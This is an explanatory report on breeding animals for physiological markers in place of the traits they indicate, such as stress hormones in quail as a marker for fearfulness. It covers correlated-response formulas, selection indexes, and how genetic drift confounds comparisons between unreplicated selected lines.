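# Breeding animals for physiological markers instead of the traits they indicate

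## What it means to breed for a marker

Most animal breeders select for the trait they want, as when a farmer who wants heavier lambs breeds from the heaviest sheep. A breeder who selects for a physiological marker instead chooses parents by measuring something inside the body that seems to indicate another trait, one that is harder to measure. Poultry scientists did this with Japanese quail by restraining the birds briefly, measuring the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood, and breeding from those with the smallest response, expecting calmer descendants. *Identification of SNPs Associated with Stress Response Traits* (Shumaker, Khatri and colleagues, 2021) dates this work back to the 1980s. The results were good enough that Satterlee and Marin (2006), in *Stressor-Induced Changes in Open-Field Behavior of Japanese Quail*, urged breeders of chickens and turkeys to consider the same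 method.

In the quail, the hormone response is the *marker*, a physiological measurement that a breeder uses to choose parents, believing that it indicates another trait. Fearfulness is the *target trait*, which the breeder wants to change. Markers are usually easy to change, and experimenters have bred animals for many of them, including blood pressure, white-cell counts, enzyme activity, cholesterol and body temperature. The target trait is less certain to change, because breeders do not choose parents for it.

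### Why breeders use markers

The most obvious reason to breed for a marker is that it can be cheaper to measure than the trait. To learn how efficiently a pig turns feed into growth, a farm has to record what that pig eats over a long period, while a blood sample takes minutes. But the blood sample gives less information about the trait. In *Physiological proxies of feed efficiency in pigs*, routine blood measures predicted feed efficiency, growth and fatness with correlations of at most 0.45 to 0.50, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation between animals.

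Other traits appear too late. In a talk that Smith (2013) reported in *The Value of Indicator Traits*, Michael MacNeil of Delta G gave American beef breeders both reasons for using stand-ins, cost and lateness. Breeders usually call any stand-in an "indicator trait", whether or not it is physiological. A dairy heifer gives no milk until she calves at about two years old, so *The value of indicator traits in the genetic improvement of dairy cattle* (1988) pooled four experiments on calves of high and low genetic merit for milk. The high-merit calves tended to have less urea in their blood after a short fast. A breeder who trusted that difference could select animals years before they gave milk.

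Bulls produce no milk, but they carry genes for milk yield and pass them to their daughters, so a breeder who measures only yield cannot judge bulls directly. Land (1981), in *Physiological criteria and genetic selection*, proposed looking for physiological traits that males do show. Hormone levels and testis growth in young males were found to be related to reproduction in females. Løvendahl (2003), in *Physiological genetics, its relationship with classical quantitative and molecular genetics*, later stated that an efficient indicator must be measurable early in life and in both sexes.

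Meat quality is even harder to breed for, because it can only be judged after slaughter, when the animal can no longer breed. Breeders can slaughter some members of each family and breed from the siblings of those with the best meat, or they can use a marker. Pigs that react badly to stress before slaughter give poor pork, and breeders found that they could identify these pigs young by having them breathe the anaesthetic halothane and watching their reaction. Groen Kennisnet's *Value of indicator traits* (2024), part of a Dutch textbook on animal breeding, credits this test and the DNA test that followed it with producing today's pig lines that are free of the problem.

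Some targets are hard to define. Pig breeders want "resilience", the capacity to stay healthy and keep growing under disease and other stress, which no instrument measures directly. *Insights into pig resilience* recommends blood-cell measures partly because they fall on a continuous scale, whereas a health record may show only whether a pig fell ill. Fearfulness is also hard to define, so it is difficult to check whether selecting for a marker has changed it. A dairy breeder can wait two years and weigh the milk, but a quail breeder must use behaviour tests, and the results need interpreting. A quail that sits still in a strange box may be frightened, but Satterlee and Marin acknowledge that other researchers have explained such behaviour by exploration, the wish for company or the avoidance of predators.

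### Physiological markers and DNA markers

A DNA test that directly detects the gene variant behind the reaction has since replaced the halothane test. Breeders also call such variants markers, but they are a different tool from physiological markers and a separate subject. A DNA marker is a stretch of the genome that stays the same throughout an animal's life, regardless of feed or handling. Once breeders have linked enough of these markers to a trait, they can choose parents by genotype without waiting for the trait to appear. *Genetic Strategies for Improving Pig Robustness* recommends this method for traits that are complicated to measure.

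In this report, "marker" means a physiological measure, such as a hormone level or an enzyme's activity, that lies between the genes and the trait. Many genes may affect it, as may the animal's age, feed and recent stress. A breeder who selects on a hormone level favours every gene variant that moves it in the chosen direction, whether or not the variant affects the target trait. Løvendahl regarded physiological and genetic markers as competing tools that breeders could also combine.

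### The steps of a selection experiment

A relationship between a marker and a trait in living animals is only a reason to try the marker. The 1988 dairy paper proposed testing blood urea next by breeding high and low lines. The procedure is fairly standard. Garland (2003), in *Selection experiments*, describes it using a colony of laboratory mice as the example. Garland's group selected for a behaviour, voluntary wheel running, but the procedure is the same for a physiological marker, except that breeders test a blood sample instead of measuring wheel running.

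Breeding for a marker starts with a founding population that has plenty of genetic variety. Highly inbred animals are useless because they are so nearly identical that selection has no variation to act on. Garland's group bought an outbred strain, let the mice mate at random for two generations, and then divided them into eight lines of ten breeding pairs each, after which mice could breed only within their own line.

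Breeders then measure every candidate parent in the same way in every generation. Each mouse lived with a wheel for six days, and the number of turns it ran on days five and six determined whether it would breed. The details of the test matter because selection acts on whatever affects the reading. Garland cites an experiment that was meant to select flies by body size by making them walk through narrower and narrower slits. Flies that were unwilling to walk also failed to get through, so the experimenters selected on a mixture of size and willingness to walk.

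The experimenter then decides what share of the animals to breed from. Breeding from a few extreme animals gives quick progress, but it also causes inbreeding and more *genetic drift*, the random change in gene frequencies that is large in small populations. Garland suggests breeding from half the animals as a compromise, which gives slower progress but a larger change in the end. Many researchers who breed rodents instead take the best male and the best female from each family and mate them with animals from other families. Every family then contributes equally, which makes drift almost as small as it would be in a population twice as large.

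Usually the experimenter breeds one line from the highest scorers and one from the lowest. These are the *selected lines*. The experimenter also keeps a control line, whose parents are picked at random, to show how far each selected line has moved from ordinary animals. *Selection of Japanese Quail for Reduced Adrenocortical Responsiveness Accelerates Puberty in Males* (Satterlee, Marin and Jones, 2002) reported average hormone levels after restraint in the 27th generation of the quail. They were 14.7 nanograms per millilitre in the high line, 7.7 in the control line and 6.3 in the low line. Most of the gap between the selected lines therefore came from the high line, and the "low stress" quail were only a little below ordinary ones. A control line also helps the experimenter recognise changes that have nothing to do with breeding. Garland's mice ran less about every fourth generation, when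 the summer humidity rose, and without controls that could have been mistaken for a failure of selection.

Comparing one selected line with one control line gives weak evidence that selection caused a difference, because any small closed population drifts. *Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* describes an experiment on wasps that used three lines of each kind, because drift is random and therefore unlikely to change all three selected lines in the same direction.

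The experimenter repeats the cycle of measuring, choosing and mating for three generations in some studies and dozens in others. The experimenter then tests the target trait in animals from every line, which is the purpose of the breeding. These animals should differ only in ancestry. Satterlee and Marin, for example, reared chicks of both quail lines together in mixed groups and tested them in random order.

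### What parents pass on

Breeding for a marker depends on its *heritability*, the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that add up and that parents pass on to their offspring. Heritability describes differences within one population in one environment, and people often misread it. Groen Kennisnet's *Misconceptions about the heritability* gives the example of the number of fingers. Genes determine this number very strongly, but nearly everyone has five on each hand, so it shows hardly any genetic variation.

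Poor measurement lowers heritability too. A farmer who checks a flock for worms only once cannot tell a resistant sheep from one that has not yet caught worms or has already recovered. This gives breeders one more reason to use a marker. *Genetic Correlation*, a lecture from the School of Environment and Rural Science at the University of New England in Australia, advises selecting on a closely related, more heritable trait when the target trait has very low heritability.

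Two traits can be "closely related" in two senses, and much of the trouble with markers comes from confusing them. A *phenotypic correlation* is how closely two measurements go together across individual animals, whatever the cause. It can be calculated from the measurements alone. A *genetic correlation* is how closely the inherited parts of two traits go together. The Australian lecture illustrates the difference with cattle. Cows that produce more milk tend to be less fertile, which is a phenotypic correlation. It could come from the strain of producing milk, or from how farmers feed their best cows. But bulls whose daughters produce more milk also tend to have less fertile daughters, and this is a genetic correlation because a bull passes only genes to his daughters. Either the same genes affect both traits, or the genes for the two traits lie close together on a chromosome and tend to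 be inherited together. The second kind of link is weaker because reproduction gradually breaks it up.

Walsh (2021) explains in *Selection on Multiple Traits* that a phenotypic correlation can arise from genes, environment or both, so two traits can be correlated without any genetic connection. Suppose that good pasture makes animals both more muscular and more fertile. Across a district, the muscular animals will be the fertile ones, and a breeder might reasonably take muscle as a marker for fertility. But the next generation would inherit the muscle without the extra fertility, which came from the pasture. The correlations of up to 0.50 between pigs' blood measurements and their performance are phenotypic, so they don't show how much of the relationship a breeder could use.

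When two traits do share genes, selecting on one shifts the other, and geneticists call that shift a *correlated response*. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives a clear example from Wilkinson's experiment on stalk-eyed flies, which carry their eyes on long stalks. In each generation he measured 50 males per line. In some lines he bred from the ten with the longest stalks for their body length, and in others from the ten with the shortest. He picked the females at random. After ten generations, the ratio of stalk length to body length averaged 1.29 in males of the long-stalked lines and 1.14 in males of the short-stalked lines. The females had also diverged, averaging 0.90 and 0.82, a gap about half as wide.

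The opposite outcome is *decoupling*: the marker changes and the expected change in the target trait does not follow.

### Four possible results

Once the marker has changed, four outcomes are possible for the target trait. One is that it changes as expected, as the female flies' eye-stalks did.

Breeding for a marker can change the trait in some tests and not in others. When Satterlee and Marin put undisturbed quail into an unfamiliar box, females from the low-hormone line froze for less time and covered more ground than females from the high-hormone line, but they did not start moving significantly sooner. Low-hormone birds that had been restrained for five minutes an hour before the test behaved much like the high-hormone birds. This matters on farms, where people routinely catch and crate birds. The evidence for this effect of restraint is a bit weak, however, because each group had 23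 birds and the difference was not significant in a direct test of whether restraint affected the two lines differently.

Breeding for a marker may also leave the target trait unchanged. *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference* describes guppies bred for the area of orange on the males. Colour is not a physiological marker, but the same reasoning applies. In theory, female preference for orange could be expected to rise along with the colour, because females who prefer orange mate with orange males and their offspring tend to inherit both the colour and the preference. In three generations, the orange area more than doubled in the line bred for more orange, but female preference in that line showed no significant response. With three generations of about 50 females each, the experiment could have missed a small change in preference, but it is unlikely to have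 missed one as large as the change in colour.

Selecting for a marker can also move the target the wrong way, because shared genes can carry a trait against the direction that selection favours. The LibreTexts chapter describes this in medium ground finches. Of 634 birds measured in 1976, only 15% survived to the next year. Heavy birds with deep bills survived better, and among birds of similar weight and bill depth, those with slightly shorter bills did better. Yet average bill length in the next generation rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres, because genes for a long bill tend to occur with genes for a deep bill and a heavy body. A breeder has the same problem when the genetic correlation between marker and target runs opposite to the phenotypic one. Good feed may raise both, so that they rise and fall together across the herd, while the genes that raise the marker lower the target. Each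 round of selection for a higher marker then lowers the target, and the breeder can't tell this from the marker.

Selecting for the same marker can also produce different results in different lines. Swallow, Hayes and colleagues (2009), in *Selection Experiments and Experimental Evolution of Performance and Physiology*, call correlated responses "notoriously more variable" than the response of the trait under selection. A breeder who has seen the marker rise steadily for ten generations therefore knows rather little about the target trait and still has to measure it.

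## How selection on a marker changes another trait

Before breeding any animals, a geneticist can estimate how much selecting on the marker should change the target trait. The calculation uses four facts about the population and one about how strictly the breeder selects.

### The two formulas

Call the marker X and the target trait Y. A breeder who measures the target itself, and chooses parents on it, can expect it to change in each generation by

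R_Y = i · h_Y² · σ_PY

R_Y is the *direct response*, the difference between the offspring's average and the average of their parents' generation. σ_PY is the target's phenotypic standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an animal and the herd average, and h_Y² is the target's heritability. The symbol i is the *selection intensity*, which Iowa State University's *Selection Response* defines as the gap between the chosen parents and the whole population, counted in standard deviations. It depends on the share of animals the breeder keeps. Van der Werf's *Genetic change of multiple traits* (2005) gives an intensity of 1.0 for keeping 38%. Keeping the best fifth gives about 1.4.

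If the breeder chooses parents on the marker instead, the target changes by

CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY

CR_Y is the correlated response in the target, and r_G is the genetic correlation between marker and target. The term i is now the intensity of selection on the marker, and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of the marker and the target.

Walsh derives this formula using *breeding values*. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the sum of its additive gene effects on that trait. Selection on the marker raises the average breeding value for the marker by i · h_X · σ_AX, where σ_AX is the standard deviation of those breeding values. If we plot every animal's breeding value for the target against its breeding value for the marker, the line through the points has a slope of r_G · σ_AY / σ_AX, which is the change in the target for each unit of change in the marker.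 Multiplying the two expressions cancels σ_AX and leaves i · h_X · r_G · σ_AY. Because σ_AY equals h_Y · σ_PY, this is the formula above.

Dividing the correlated response by the direct response shows which method works faster. At equal selection intensity, nearly everything cancels:

CR_Y / R_Y = r_G · h_X / h_Y

Selecting on the marker improves the target more than selecting on the target itself only if this ratio is above 1. Since a genetic correlation cannot exceed 1, the marker has to be more heritable than the target, and the correlation has to be strong enough to preserve that advantage. The University of New England's *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction* gives examples of selecting salmon on length to increase their weight. With heritabilities of 0.16 for length and 0.09 for weight, and a genetic correlation of 0.95, selecting on length adds 27% more weight than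 selecting on weight. If the correlation is only 0.15, it adds 80% less. Even with a correlation of 0.95, selecting on length adds 39% less if the heritability of weight is 0.39.

Selection intensities for the marker and the target often differ. A breeder who can measure the marker in both sexes but the target only in females can select more strictly on the marker, which Walsh lists among the main reasons for indirect selection. A marker that breeders can measure in young animals also shortens each generation. To compare gains per year, breeders divide each response by its generation length.

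### A worked example

Suppose a breeder keeps the best fifth of the animals, so i = 1.4. The marker has a heritability of 0.40, and the target has a heritability of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 10 units. A marker is most attractive in a case like this invented one, where the target is hard to improve and the marker is fairly easy to change.

Direct selection gains 1.4 × 0.10 × 10 = 1.40 units per generation. For the marker, the product of the square roots of the two heritabilities is 0.20, so the correlated response is 1.4 × 0.20 × 10 × r_G, or 2.8 × r_G. With a genetic correlation of 0.6, this is 1.68 units, a fifth more than direct selection. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 0.56 units, and the breeder would need generations 40% as long to match direct selection. The two methods give equal gains per generation at a correlation of 0.5.

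When the genetic correlation is zero, selecting on the marker does not improve the target trait. The marker still rises by i · h_X² = 0.56 of its own standard deviations per generation, because its response does not depend on the correlation. After five generations it has risen by 2.8 standard deviations, so a graph of the marker shows a large gain even though the target has not improved.

A target trait can change less than its marker without the two having become decoupled. At a genetic correlation of 0.6, the target gains 1.68 units, or 0.168 of its standard deviation, while the marker gains 0.56 of its own. The target moves only 0.3 times as far as the marker, even though selecting on this marker improves the target more than direct selection would. In general, the target moves r_G · h_Y / h_X times as far as the marker. Even a perfect genetic correlation would give only half the marker's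 movement here, because the target is much less heritable. To test for decoupling, an experimenter should compare the target's change with the formula's prediction, because comparing it with the marker's change makes many good markers look like failures.

Short experiments are also hard to interpret because the expected change is small. With a correlation of 0.2, five generations of selection would shift the target trait by 0.28 standard deviations, which a test on a few dozen animals could easily miss.

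### Why a phenotypic correlation can mislead

The formulas do not include the phenotypic correlation, although it is usually the first thing people measure. Walsh shows the mistake that follows from using it. Suppose a breeder selects on trait X, and the chosen parents are 10 units above average in X. Because X is correlated with trait Y across animals, the same parents are also 5 units above average in Y, which has a heritability of 0.3. The response in Y could be positive, negative or zero, because the parents' high Y may have come from their environment, as with muscle and fertility on good pasture. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply 5 by 0.3 and expect the offspring to gain 1.5 units in Y.

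The size of the problem depends on the heritabilities. The part of the covariance that comes from genes and the part that comes from the environment add up to the whole, and from this it follows that

r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + √(1 − h_X²) · √(1 − h_Y²) · r_E

where r_P is the phenotypic correlation and r_E is the correlation between the environmental influences on the two traits. In the invented example, this works out at 0.20 · r_G + 0.73 · r_E. The environment counts for more than three times as much as the genes, mostly because the target has such a low heritability.

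This breeder could therefore infer very little about the genetic correlation from a phenotypic correlation of 0.5. The genetic correlation could be zero, if r_E were 0.68, or even −0.6, if r_E were 0.84, and then selecting for a higher marker would lower the target by 1.68 units per generation. Conversely, if the environment contributes nothing to the correlation, the useful genetic correlation of 0.6 produces a phenotypic correlation of only 0.12, which many researchers would dismiss. So phenotypic correlations are least informative for targets with low heritability, which are the ones breeders are tempted to improve by using markers. Walsh adds that the two kinds of correlation often have the same sign and a similar size in practice, so a phenotypic correlation is a reasonable reason to investigate.

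Estimating the genetic correlation requires measurements on relatives. One method is to measure the marker in parents and the target in their offspring, which removes the environmental influences that act on both traits within one animal. The covariance between a parent's marker and its offspring's target is half the genetic covariance. Measuring the target in parents and the marker in offspring gives a second estimate, and Walsh averages the two. However, this method requires measuring the target in many families, and breeders adopted the marker to avoid that work.

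### Where a genetic correlation comes from

One of the two sources of genetic correlation is *pleiotropy*, in which the same gene affects both traits. If a gene variant raises a hormone level and also makes an animal more fearful, each round of selection for lower hormone levels also reduces fearfulness, because it makes the variant less common.

When the traits depend on different genes whose variants tend to occur together in the same animals, the association is called *linkage disequilibrium*. The genes do not have to be neighbours on a chromosome, because mate choice can also create the association, as LibreTexts explains and theory predicted for the guppies.

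How fast reproduction breaks up an association between two genes depends on where the genes lie. Under random mating, the association shrinks each generation by a fraction equal to the rate at which the genes separate. For genes on different chromosomes that rate is one half, so only about 3% of the association remains after five generations. For close neighbours that separate 1% of the time, 95% remains after five generations and about 60% after fifty. Selection on a marker that depends on loosely linked genes may therefore change the other trait at first and then stop changing it, even though the marker continues to respond.

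Genetic correlations caused by pleiotropy are more durable, but they are the net result of all the genes involved, some of which may raise both marker and target while others raise the marker and lower the target. A correlation near zero can mean that the traits share no genes, or that they share many genes whose effects cancel out. Estimates of the correlation in the starting population cannot separate these cases, which behave quite differently once selection begins.

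### How selection changes the correlation

The genetic correlation between two traits depends on how common each gene variant is, which selection changes. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* (Bohren, Hill and Robertson, 1966) modelled this process on a computer over nine generations. The model has four genes. One affects only the first trait, one affects only the second, one raises both, and one raises the first but lowers the second. In each generation, the best 40% of the population on a single trait become parents.

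In one run, all the genes have equal effects, and every variant starts at a frequency of 50% except the one that raises the first trait and lowers the second, which starts at 20%. The initial genetic correlation is about 0.14. Selection on the first trait makes the conflicting variant more common, and after nine generations the second trait has fallen by 0.39 standard deviations. Selection on the second trait makes the variant rarer, and the first trait rises by 0.38. The same starting population therefore gives correlated responses in opposite directions, depending on which trait the breeder selects. Bohren and colleagues suspected that such conflicting genes, at frequencies away from 50%, were the most common cause of unequal responses in real experiments.

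Another run starts with a genetic correlation of exactly zero, because the gene that raises both traits and the gene with opposing effects cancel out. Nine generations of selection on the first trait leave the second unchanged, but selecting on the second raises the first by 0.77 standard deviations. This limits what the *reciprocal test* can show. In that test, an experimenter selects on the target trait and checks whether the marker changes too. If it does, the two traits share some genetic basis, but selecting on the marker may still fail to change the target. The evidence for blood urea in dairy calves has this limitation, because it came from animals that differed in genetic merit for milk.

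A rare variant that raises both marker and target can also make high and low lines respond unequally. Selection for a high marker makes the variant more common, which increases the genetic variation that the two traits share, so the target responds faster. Selection for a low marker soon eliminates the variant, which then contributes nothing more to the response. Bohren and colleagues used this to explain an experiment by Clayton and others on fruit flies. Flies bred for more bristles on the underside of the abdomen also grew more bristles on the side of the thorax, but flies bred for fewer abdominal bristles showed no matching decline. A change in the target in only one of the two lines is therefore consistent with a real genetic link.

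Four genes are too few for most traits. Bohren and colleagues calculated that with more genes the inequality takes longer to develop but still appears, and that it is greatest when the lines are about halfway to the limit of what selection can achieve.

The correlation can also change when the traits depend on so many genes that no single variant becomes noticeably more or less common. An animal with poor variants of some genes can still pass the breeder's test if it has good variants of others, so among the chosen parents, good variants of one gene tend to occur with poor variants of another. This association, called linkage disequilibrium, is created by selection and hides part of the genetic variation that the two traits share. The loss is larger when the selected trait is more heritable, because the test then sorts animals more accurately by their genes. Two traits with different heritabilities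 therefore give unequal correlated responses, and the inequality grows with the strength of selection, the number of generations and the size of the genetic correlation. Breeders prefer markers with high heritability, so they can expect selection on a marker to lose more of its effectiveness in this way than direct selection does.

### How well the predictions work

The formula for a correlated response is exact only for the first generation or so. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, considers the starting genetic variances good enough to predict a few generations of response, but almost useless once variant frequencies have changed much. Bohren and colleagues concluded that correlated responses become unpredictable sooner than direct ones. Every gene that affects a trait makes a positive contribution to its genetic variance, so changes at individual genes tend to average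 out. The covariance between two traits comes only from the genes they share, and some of these may contribute negatively, so a few changes can alter the total a great deal.

Falconer selected mice for growth on either a rich or a poor diet, treating growth on each diet as a separate trait. He then calculated the genetic correlation that would have produced the observed responses. Selection on the two diets gave similar values over the first four generations, 0.67 and 0.65, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations five to thirteen. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so by then the starting figures no longer described the mice. Estimates and responses agreed better in other experiments. When Reeve and Robertson selected some lines of fruit flies for wing length and others for thorax length, the correlation they had estimated beforehand closely matched the responses in both sets of lines.

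Many such comparisons are hard to judge because the prediction is a single number without a margin of error. Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, calculated that margin for an experiment on the flowers of *Dalechampia scandens*, a tropical vine. In two closely related kinds of the plant, they estimated the genetic variances and correlations of the floral traits from a systematic set of crosses, then selected for higher and lower values four times in succession. The direct and correlated responses all stayed within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide, mostly because of genetic drift. When the team analysed the data together, the responses were unequal in the two directions and smaller than predicted in both kinds.

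I would not read this as a success for the formula, since a wide enough range will contain almost any result.

 The agreement in *Dalechampia* mainly shows that an experiment of ordinary size cannot test the prediction very strictly.

The prediction failed more clearly in medaka, a small Japanese fish. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes lines selected for large and small bodies, whose responses were predicted from the genetic variation in a control line. Body size changed less than predicted, and the observed and predicted ranges did not overlap even after the researchers allowed for drift and estimation error. The prediction for maturity was in the wrong direction. The evidence for this mismatch was strong in the large line and borderline in the small one.

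Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad (2022), in *A method to predict the response to directional selection*, list several reasons for errors like these. The experimenter may have left out a trait that was also under selection, estimated the genetic variances badly, or assumed that the relationship between genes and traits is a straight line when it is actually curved. They also cite earlier research in which the errors often did not average out to zero, so repeating the experiment would not necessarily remove them.

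### Combining the marker with the trait

A breeder does not have to choose between the marker and the target. A *selection index* adds up several measurements of an animal, each multiplied by a weight, to give the best available estimate of its breeding value. With a marker X and a target Y, the index is

I = b_X · X + b_Y · Y

and the weights come from the equation b = P⁻¹G. P is a table of the variances and covariances of the measurements, and G lists the covariance of each measurement with the breeding value for the target. Dividing by P in this way prevents the index from counting the same information twice when the measurements overlap. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, set out what a breeder must know to find the weights: the economic value of each trait, its standard deviation and heritability, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between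 every pair of traits.

Van der Werf's example uses the weight and feed intake of cattle, which have a genetic correlation of 0.5. If the breeder wants only heavier cattle, both measurements get positive coefficients in the selection index, because genes that make cattle eat more also tend to make them grow more. Selecting on this index adds 6.93 kilograms per generation, compared with 6.80 for selecting on weight alone. Recording every animal's feed intake adds little because weight is already quite heritable. If the breeder also counts a high cost for feed, the coefficient for feed intake becomes negative.

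An index helps more in the invented example, where the target's heritability is only 0.10. The gains below are in units of the target per generation and were calculated assuming that the environment does not add to the correlation between marker and target.

| Genetic correlation | Target only | Marker only | Index of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 2.07 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
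| 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

With the right weights, the index is never worse than direct selection, because a useless marker gets a weight of zero. But the breeder has to know that the marker is useless. Suppose the breeder sees a phenotypic correlation of 0.12, believes that it reflects a genetic correlation of 0.6, and sets the weights accordingly. If the correlation comes entirely from the environment, the target will improve by 0.82 units per generation instead of the expected 2.07. That is less than direct selection would achieve, but more than selection on the marker alone, which would not improve the target at all.

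A marker adds less when the breeder can already judge the target trait well. *Maximizing Genetic Gain in Constrained Breeding Schemes* (Woolliams, 1998) gives the expected gains in milk yield for several breeding schemes. Efficient progeny testing, which judges bulls by their daughters' milk, gains 0.133 standard deviations a year. Adding an excellent marker, with a heritability of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of 0.75 with yield, raises this to between 0.144 and 0.149. In a scheme that breeds from very young animals, before they have milk records of their own, the same marker raises the gain from 0.170 to 0.284. Selecting on the marker alone, with normal reproduction, gains 0.135.

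Most breeding programmes now use a statistical method called best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which combines the records of an animal and all its relatives and calculates the index weights automatically. BLUP still depends on the genetic correlations that the breeder supplies, and these change as the programme proceeds. Selecting for two traits together tends to use up the variation in genes that improve both, leaving variation in those that improve one at the other's expense. Bohren and colleagues recommended estimating the correlations afresh in each generation.

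Even a precise-looking estimate can be wrong from the start. *The value of indicator traits in the genetic improvement of dairy cattle* put the product h_X · h_Y · r_G for blood urea and milk yield at −0.27, with a standard error of 0.05. An estimate more than five standard errors from zero would normally be convincing, and it made low urea a promising marker. Three trials had suggested the link, but Woolliams then ran another with more statistical power than those three combined and did not find it.

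## How to tell a real effect from chance

Lines bred for high and low levels of a marker may differ clearly in the target trait even when selection on the marker did not cause the difference. Testing more animals makes breeders more likely to attribute such a difference to selection by mistake.

### How drift separates two lines

Each line descends from a small number of parents, and each parent passes on a random half of its genes. By chance, a variant can become common in one line and disappear from the other. The lines never interbreed, so these differences accumulate. After twenty generations, the lines differ in the marker because of selection, but they also differ somewhat by chance in ear length, litter size and nearly every other heritable trait.

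How far they drift apart depends on inbreeding. The *inbreeding coefficient*, f, is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in the founding population. Walsh (2015), in *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*, shows that drift gives the averages of separate lines a variance of about 2f times the additive genetic variance of the founders. The difference between two lines has twice that variance. Its standard deviation, in units of the trait's own phenotypic standard deviation (SD), is therefore

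2 · √f · h_Y

In *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, Falconer (1973) bred each line from eight pairs, which in theory brings f to 27% by generation 20. For a trait with a heritability of 0.4, the formula then predicts that two such lines would typically differ by about 0.66 SD, even if nobody had selected for the trait. Walsh compares the theory with an experiment on flour beetles that followed twelve populations at each of four population sizes for 20 generations. Pupal weights diverged about as much as predicted, except that the smallest populations diverged less than predicted in the later generations.

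Testing more animals from the same two lines only measures their averages more precisely, and drift really has moved those averages. If the marker and target had no genetic connection in the mouse example, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would still find a difference in about 40% of line pairs with 20 animals tested per line, 68% with 100, and 85% with 500. The test only shows whether the two lines differ, which they nearly always do, so the experimenter needs more lines to find out whether selection caused the difference.

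Kane, Garland and Carter (2008), in *Basal Metabolic Rate of Aged Mice Is Affected by Random Genetic Drift*, compared four lines of mice bred for wheel running with four control lines. They expected the runners to burn more energy at rest. The selected and control groups did not differ significantly, but lines within the same group differed significantly from each other, in females after adjusting for body weight and in males before adjusting for it. An experimenter with only one line of each kind could easily have ended up with two that differed, and attributed the difference to selection for running.

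### Henderson's guidelines

Many laboratories can afford only one pair of lines. Norman Henderson, a psychologist at Oberlin College, proposed in 1989 that researchers should attribute a difference between lines to selection only if it met one of three conditions: it appeared in replicate lines, it matched strong predictions on several measures, or it was more than a quarter of the difference in the selected trait, with both measured in standard deviations.

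Henderson (1997), in *Spurious associations in unreplicated selected lines*, estimated how large a difference drift alone can produce between selected lines. If the new trait has a heritability above 0.40 and the lines are moderately inbred, they will often differ by at least one SD but seldom by more than two. Highly inbred lines differ more. Walsh's formula gives similar figures at an inbreeding coefficient of 50% and a heritability of 0.4: about a quarter of line pairs would differ by more than one SD, and about one in forty by more than two.

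The quarter rule can reject real effects. The formula for a correlated response implies that the expected ratio of the two differences is r_G · h_Y / h_X. If the genetic correlation is 0.4 and h_Y is half of h_X, the ratio is 0.2, and a real effect fails. With those heritabilities, an effect would pass only if the genetic correlation were above 0.5.

Suppose the two lines are 4 SDs apart in the marker. The target should then differ by 0.8 SD, less than the 1.0 SD the rule requires. But a target with a heritability of 0.10 also drifts less. At the mouse experiment's inbreeding of 27%, drift alone would separate the lines by 0.8 SD or more in only about 1.5% of cases, so the rule would reject fairly good evidence.

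The test can also be too lenient. In *Artificial selection for basal metabolic rate in laboratory mice*, Konarzewski, Ksiazek and Lapo bred a single pair of lines for high and low resting metabolism. In generation 19, the lines differed by 2.5 SDs. If they were as inbred as Falconer's, drift alone would carry about a third of unrelated traits with a heritability of 0.4 past the threshold of a quarter of that difference, or about 0.6 SD. Henderson's 1997 paper identifies both difficult cases, which are new traits with low heritability relative to the selected one and lines that are not far apart to begin with.

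A better method is to calculate the limits of drift for each trait. Majdak, Ossyra and colleagues (2016), in *A new mouse model of ADHD for medication development*, did this for one line of mice bred for activity in the home cage and one unselected line. They combined the inbreeding coefficient, published heritabilities and the number of families tested into a 95% range for drift. Several differences that were significant at the 5% level fell inside that range. In one case, so did the difference in activity. Drift is a poor explanation for that difference because they had selected for activity for many generations, so a difference inside the limits may still be real. The limits also depend on heritabilities estimated in other populations of mice. Henderson asked researchers always to report inbreeding coefficients, which the calculation requires.

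The condition about strong predictions is harder to apply. If a theory predicts the direction of five independent differences, there is a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right by luck. But scores on five tests of fearfulness probably depend on many of the same genes, so genetic drift would move them together, and agreement among them may be little better evidence than one result.

Researchers disagree about how well such guidelines can compensate for having only a single pair of lines. Swallow and Garland (2005), in *Selection Experiments as a Tool in Evolutionary and Comparative Physiology*, warn that a lack of replication can seriously undermine conclusions about differences between lines. Konarzewski, Książek and Łapo (2005), in *Artificial Selection on Metabolic Rates and Related Traits in Rodents*, applied Henderson's guidelines to published experiments and judged that most of the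 unreplicated results were probably robust enough to attribute to selection. They work with unreplicated lines themselves, but they state that the guidelines cannot replace an analysis based on replicates.

### Real effects that experiments miss

An experiment can also miss a real effect of selection on the target. The invented marker with a genetic correlation of 0.2 would shift its target by 0.28 SD in five generations. An experimenter would need to test about 200 animals from each line to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift against a control line. Comparing a high line with a low line doubles the expected difference and cuts the number to about 50 per line, but many behaviour studies test fewer than that. Drift adds uncertainty because it can shrink a real difference as easily as enlarge it.

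Kane and colleagues could have missed a modest genetic link between running and resting metabolism. Their main analyses of resting metabolism used 50 females and 57 males from eight lines, or about seven of each sex per line. The mice were also about 90 weeks old, whereas selection had acted on running at six to eight weeks.

Poor measurement hides effects too. Konarzewski and colleagues estimated that instrument error and fluctuations in body weight lower the repeatability of oxygen measurements by about a third. Noise of that size would make any gap between lines look about 18% smaller when expressed in standard deviations. In behavioural tests, the conditions can matter more than the precision of the measurement, as they may have for the quail that Satterlee and Marin restrained before testing.

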